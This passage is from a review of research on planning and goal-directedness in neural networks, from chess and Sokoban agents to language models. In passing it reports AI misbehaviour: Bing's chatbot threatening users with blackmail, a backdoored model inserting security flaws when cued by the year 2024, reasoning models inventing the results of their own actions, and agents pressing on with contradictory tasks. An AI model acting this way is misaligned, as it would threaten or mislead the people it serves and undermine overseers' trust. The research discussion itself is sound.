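### Two lines of play

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied longer sequences of moves in the same network and found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the information about the seventh was weak. Seven moves is slightly further than the four to six estimated for people playing four in a row, but the games and methods differ too much for a real comparison.

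Cruz then chose 609 puzzles with two first moves that Leela rated about equally. Disrupting the activity on the square of one line's follow-up move often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. We would expect this if Leela compares the two moves by where they lead, and it is the most direct evidence of comparison in the chess experiments.

Disrupting the squares of the opponent's replies, however, had no clear direct effect, although probes could detect some information about those replies. A player who searches has to consider replies, but the ones in these puzzles may have been too obvious to need much work. Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

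In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used features to trace how a newer version of Leela arrives at each move it considers. In one position, White's queen could give checkmate at once, but Leela gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. The researchers traced this to features that put too much weight on a white pawn's role in defence.

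They found that the computations for different moves ran largely in parallel, whereas an ordinary search program explores one line and then another. This could be a form of search, but Leela's design also makes separate computations for each move more likely. The final part of the network scores each move from the activity on the squares where it starts and ends, so these computations could develop even if the network never compared what the moves lead to.

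Looking ahead also doesn't guarantee that Leela plays the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the right move but the full network chose another. About 87 per cent of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead.

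On these puzzles, Leela still showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favoured safe play too strongly, so they steered Leela to give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. With the same change, Leela solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had solved before.

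### Routes in a box-pushing game

The clearest evidence of search comes from networks that play Sokoban, the box-pushing game from the planning competition. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They studied a network trained by reinforcement learning to push four boxes onto four targets. The network had no separate program for simulating the game or searching through moves.

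The researchers trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows, the probes' outputs usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets before the player had made the moves.

To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short route or a long one. The network normally chose the short one. They added the direction for "never step here" to the activity at squares on the short route, and an arrow towards the long route at its start. When they did this in the third layer, the player took the long route and still solved the level 98.8 per cent of the time. In another 200 levels, a similar change made the player push a box along a longer route 80.6 per cent of the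 time. Random changes of similar size succeeded 27.8 per cent of the time in the first test and 4.1 per cent in the second.

This shows that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker and comes mainly from examples. In one, the network began to plan a direct route for a box, then switched to a longer one because the direct route was impossible. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before its first move, which shows that the network could use the extra time to improve its plan.

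Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure in a network with the same design. Some parts of its activity, which they call path channels, record which way a box or the player will move from each square. The network extends these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. If a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, so another route can form.

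When two routes lead to the same target, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes and removed the connections through which the routes compete. Both routes then stayed active, so the network could no longer choose between them. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

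This network represents several futures, discards those that fail and chooses among the rest, so it searches. But it evaluates routes crudely. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it measures their length. It tends to pick the shorter route because that route usually connects a box to its target first.

### What carries over to language models

None of the experiments on chess or Sokoban tested a language model, but Leela, like GPT-3, was trained to make predictions. An earlier version of Leela had played games with the help of a search program, and the network learned to predict which moves that search would favour. Learning to predict a planner's choices was therefore enough to produce some look-ahead in the network itself. This supports the argument that a model could learn to plan by predicting text written by people who planned. But Leela's training data showed how strongly the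 search favoured each move, whereas a text seldom shows the alternatives its author rejected.

The Sokoban network is less like a language model. It learned from rewards, runs its layers three times before each move, and keeps its activity from one move to the next, so it can keep improving a route without writing out intermediate steps. But Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban ResNet, which doesn't rerun its layers or carry activity between moves.

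Language models trained on text can represent a later word in advance and prepare for it, as the experiments with "rabbit" and "an accountant" showed, and they compute a little in advance for later tokens. The evidence about untaken paths comes from small transformers trained only on graphs. Networks trained on games are the only ones in which researchers have changed what one option leads to and seen the choice move towards another, or seen two plans compete until one was left. Nobody has shown this kind of search inside a single forward pass of a large language model, though a reasoning model can compare alternatives in the text it writes.

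That may be partly because search is harder to detect in language. A chess puzzle has a best sequence of moves that researchers can look for, but a couplet can continue well in many ways, and the text doesn't show alternatives that the model considered and dropped.

The override that Sandmann and colleagues found in Leela has a parallel in language models. They cite experiments in which a model's middle layers contained the right answer, but its last layers replaced it when the prompt included false examples.

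## Do language models pursue goals?

Researchers rewarded the Sokoban network for getting boxes onto targets, and it learned to choose routes that did so. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text accurately and never rewarded it for acting to bring about an outcome, so a common objection in the early 2020s was that it could not have goals. In a forum discussion, *Is the Work on AI Alignment Relevant to GPT*, one person asked whether anyone could interpret such systems as having goals at all. Another replied that GPT-3 was far too stupid to judge by, and that the point was to prepare for smarter systems.

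The objection describes GPT-3's training correctly. Whether that training rules out goals depends on what counts as having one.

### Playing a character

Suppose a prompt begins a story about a thief who wants to open a museum safe. A good language model will have her watch the guards to learn when they change shifts, then pick the right night. Her actions depend on her goal, but the model would continue the story just as well if the next paragraph turned to a guard who wanted to catch her. A language model can therefore write about goal-seeking in detail without sharing the character's goal.

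Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe chatbots in the same way. A hidden prompt introduces a helpful assistant, and the network continues the conversation as such a character would. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail and declared its love for them. On this account, the conversation had led the network to play a familiar character, such as the rejected lover, and had not exposed hidden goals. Shanahan and his co-authors argue that a base model has no goals of its own.

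Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate how a chatbot plays a character. A person picks an object, say a teapot, and sticks to it. A chatbot need not pick anything, because it can make each answer fit the earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. They think the network also keeps many possible characters open, and the conversation gradually narrows them down.

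Shanahan and colleagues also point out that an easy remedy is to let the chatbot write the object down in a hidden monologue. Reasoning models now write something like this before they answer, so they can record a goal and return to it. The role-play account matters less once a chatbot can send emails or move money. If a chatbot playing a thief empties a real bank account, the owner loses the money whether or not the network wanted it, and they accept that the distinction between playing a role and having a goal then starts to look moot.

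Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) update the account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from text, and that further training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, a stable goal is more likely to belong to the Assistant than to the thief, whom the model simulates only until the story ends.

### Goals that help to predict behaviour

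The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in saying a system has a goal if doing so helps us predict what it does, regardless of what is inside it. If we assume that a chess program's goal is to win, we can predict, without knowing its code, that it will move its queen out of danger. By this standard, a chatbot playing a character can have a goal if assuming that goal helps us predict its behaviour.

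In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. In their example, a mouse in the middle of a row of squares sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Someone who knows nothing about the mouse's goals gives each direction a probability of 0.5, so the average logarithm of the probability they give to its actual move is ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

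Someone who supposes that the mouse wants the cheese gives each move a probability proportional to

e^(βU)

where U is the value of the result and β is how reliably the mouse pursues it. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, setting β to ln 2 gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which matches the mouse. The average logarithm is then

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

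The mouse's goal-directedness is the improvement in prediction, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two directions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves can be predicted equally well from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to the score for anyone who wants to distinguish the two cases. The score also does not separate goals from habits, which is a more serious problem for the comparison with people. A mouse that kept running to the cheese even after the cheese had made it ill would still score 0.69 for wanting cheese.

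Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the answer also depends on how researchers describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or any food, and its path is the same in each case. If there are two mice in the maze, one that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing its rival or may have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, since a score shows only how well a chosen description fits the behavior. Their examples seem to support the weaker conclusion that tests can rule out some descriptions but can never narrow them down to one. For example, researchers can replace the cheese with bread and see where the mouse goes.

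### Training on results

Reinforcement learning weakens the original objection more directly, because a reasoning model's training depends on whether its attempts succeed. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* argues that even a predictor could move towards goal-seeking if its output affected the text it later trained on, because training could then favour predictions that help make themselves true. The essay adds that this would not mean GPT wanted anything.

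Training with rewards can also produce habits, as it did for the model-free learner in the two-step task. The fact that a model was trained with rewards therefore does not show that its behaviour depends on what it expects to happen.

However, it matters whether a model's own answers determine its rewards. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Marc-André Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical copies of small language models. Both copies received the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. In every pair, that copy later learned a new task faster. Copies that received no reward signal learned about as fast as those without control, so the difference came mostly from a benefit of having control. The two copies had also practised different answers, and learning faster is not the same as having a goal. Still, the experiment shows that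 control over rewards can change a model in ways that the same rewards alone do not.

### Using the abilities a model has

A model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, count only the second as a lack of goal-directedness. They calculate

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

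Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's towers average 16 cm, and its abilities would allow 17 cm. The model then scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. A weak model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

To estimate what each model could do, the researchers tested the parts of the task separately. For the tower task, they asked the model to find the height of a single block. Each measurement had a typical error of a tenth of the height, but the model could measure as often as it liked, and averaging four measurements halves the error. They then simulated the towers the model would build if it measured as carefully in the full task as it had in this test. In another task, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it also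 had to build the towers while a fifth of its actions changed at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted its work. A final task combined all of this with measuring.

The study tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task for each of three, four and five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but most models fell short even on problems this small. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor tower without measuring again. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though it still fell short of full goal-directedness. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

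The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score measures something fairly general, though it is less clear what. Developers may train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such training could conflict with careful measuring. A low score could then reflect competing goals rather than a lack of goals, just as a builder might skip a measurement because he wants his lunch. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions, so these scores provide little evidence about the models that do long tasks today.

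### When the reward or the route changes

None of these scores shows whether a model would act differently if the result lost its value, which outcome devaluation tests in rats. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran the closest test so far on ordinary tasks. They asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from one country or another. Each model's choices fitted a consistent ranking, which predicted about 94 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back.

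The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The outcome was high in the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of language models picked the better entry without seeing the promised outcome. The researchers used the same method to compare other pairs of prompts.

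| First prompt | Second prompt | First entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Winning brings an outcome the model ranks high | Winning brings an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Does not urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning brings something harmful | Mentions no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could write better when the prompt told them to, but they did not do so to bring about an outcome that matched their stated preferences. Consistent choices are therefore poor evidence that a model will work towards what it chooses. The harmful outcomes did have an effect, but the researchers had picked causes that the models had probably learned to avoid. The wording may have acted as a cue, much as the year 2024 did for the model trained to insert security flaws.

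Unlike the rats, which had eaten the pellets and then been ill, the models had only read about a sponsor. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, distinguish between changes that come from a description and changes that come from the consequences of a machine's own actions. In people, the two can have different effects. The paper cites an experiment in which people learned to fear a face by getting a shock, by watching someone else get one, or by hearing that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, those who had only heard about the shock did not react.

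A description also makes it easier for a language model to continue a familiar story about how people respond. A better devaluation test would therefore let the model learn the outcome of each action by taking it, as the rats did.

Researchers can also change the route to a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every trial. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of trials, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In other grids, where two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in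 67 per cent of trials.

A goal-directed model should fetch a key because a door is locked, so fetching it when there is no door looks more like habit. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. It left the key alone in most trials without a door, so the association did not completely control its behaviour. People playing the two-step task also mixed goal-directed and habitual choices.

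Agents that operate a computer can fail to notice when a task no longer makes sense. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested them on several kinds of task, including some with contradictory goals. Even with prompts meant to make them more careful, GPT-4.1 showed what the paper calls "blind goal-directedness" in 46.6 per cent of the contradictory tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 in 93.3 per cent. By the definition used for people and rats, carrying on after the goal has stopped making sense is evidence against goal-directed behaviour. But these agents may have been pursuing the simpler goal of finishing whatever the user had asked for.

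### Looking for a goal inside the model

In the grid experiment, Arghal's team also trained probes to read GPT-OSS-20B's activity before the model began to reason. On average, the probes' best guess at the goal square was less than two squares away. They were worse at finding walls. On average, about 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map that the probes recovered. Some of its mistakes may therefore have come from a wrong picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

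This doesn't show that the model used the location the probes read. The researchers copied in activity from a grid with the goal or the player elsewhere, but this changed the model's choices only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or just before the move. Changing every layer at the grid tokens is a lot like giving the model a different grid. Arghal and colleagues say they have not yet established a causal link between what the probes read and what the model does.

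Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found better evidence for an estimate of whether the present approach is working, which an agent needs in order to pursue a goal. They used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant tries to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. Once the assistant has discovered the rule, its next paragraph satisfies that rule at some point. They fed these conversations to Qwen3-8B and subtracted its average activity before that point from its average activity after it. They call the resulting direction the value axis.

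On competition mathematics problems, Qwen's activity lay further up this axis when it considered its answer correct, and dropped just before it wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Steering the model up the axis made it persist, while steering it down made it backtrack more often. So Qwen has an internal signal that tracks how well a task is going and affects whether it continues, across tasks as different as mathematics and guessing a rule.

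The signal is not itself a goal. When Jiang and colleagues raised the value of one option in a list the user had supplied, the model did not choose it more often. The signal can also be wrong about progress. The researchers trained models to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", and those models wrote fewer explanatory comments in their code when they had to use that word in variable names. Steering a model towards high confidence has the same effect, but naming a variable "grapefruit" does not make a program more likely to work.

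### Whole projects

A long job tests whether an agent can keep to a goal through many actions and recover when something goes wrong. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measured how often judges considered the result at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent in November 2026.

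Language-model agents can now pursue goals, if that means completing varied jobs to a standard that a client would accept, though they still fail more often than they succeed. They also do well by Dennett's standard, because it would be hard to predict what such an agent does next without supposing that it is trying to finish the project. But the goal comes from the client's brief, and a finished project does not show whether the agent would have stopped if the client had lost interest halfway through.

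### Borrowed goals and lasting ones

Someone who takes on a freelance project usually has reasons, such as paying the rent, that outlast the project. To find out whether a model has anything comparable, researchers can start a new conversation that carries nothing over, not even notes the model has saved for itself. Schulz and Scheuber call this a fresh start. A goal that training has built into the parameters survives a fresh start, unlike one that came only from the prompt.

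Even within one task, an agent may not keep to the goal in its prompt. *Technical Report* (2025) tested this goal drift with agents that managed a simulated share portfolio, where a goal such as reducing emissions could conflict with maximising profit. The researchers switched goals during a run and then asked the agents what they were trying to do. Agents that had drifted mostly described a compromise, such as balancing profitable and low-emission shares, and their descriptions generally matched their behaviour.

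Further training does leave tendencies that persist in new conversations. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment consistently preferred some lives to others, though no prompt specified which to prefer. Training may also give the Assistant character lasting aims such as being helpful. These aims could belong to the model even though a company put them there, since people do not choose their first goals either. But a lasting goal, unlike a mere tendency, should lead the model to work toward it in new situations, and the preferences that Zhou and Ackerman measured did not.

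Models also differ from people when nobody gives them a goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose what to pursue. People explored gradually, learned to achieve their goals, and differed considerably from one another. Most of the models either kept using the first solution they found or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model behaved much alike. Having the models reason in writing or take on different personalities helped only a little.
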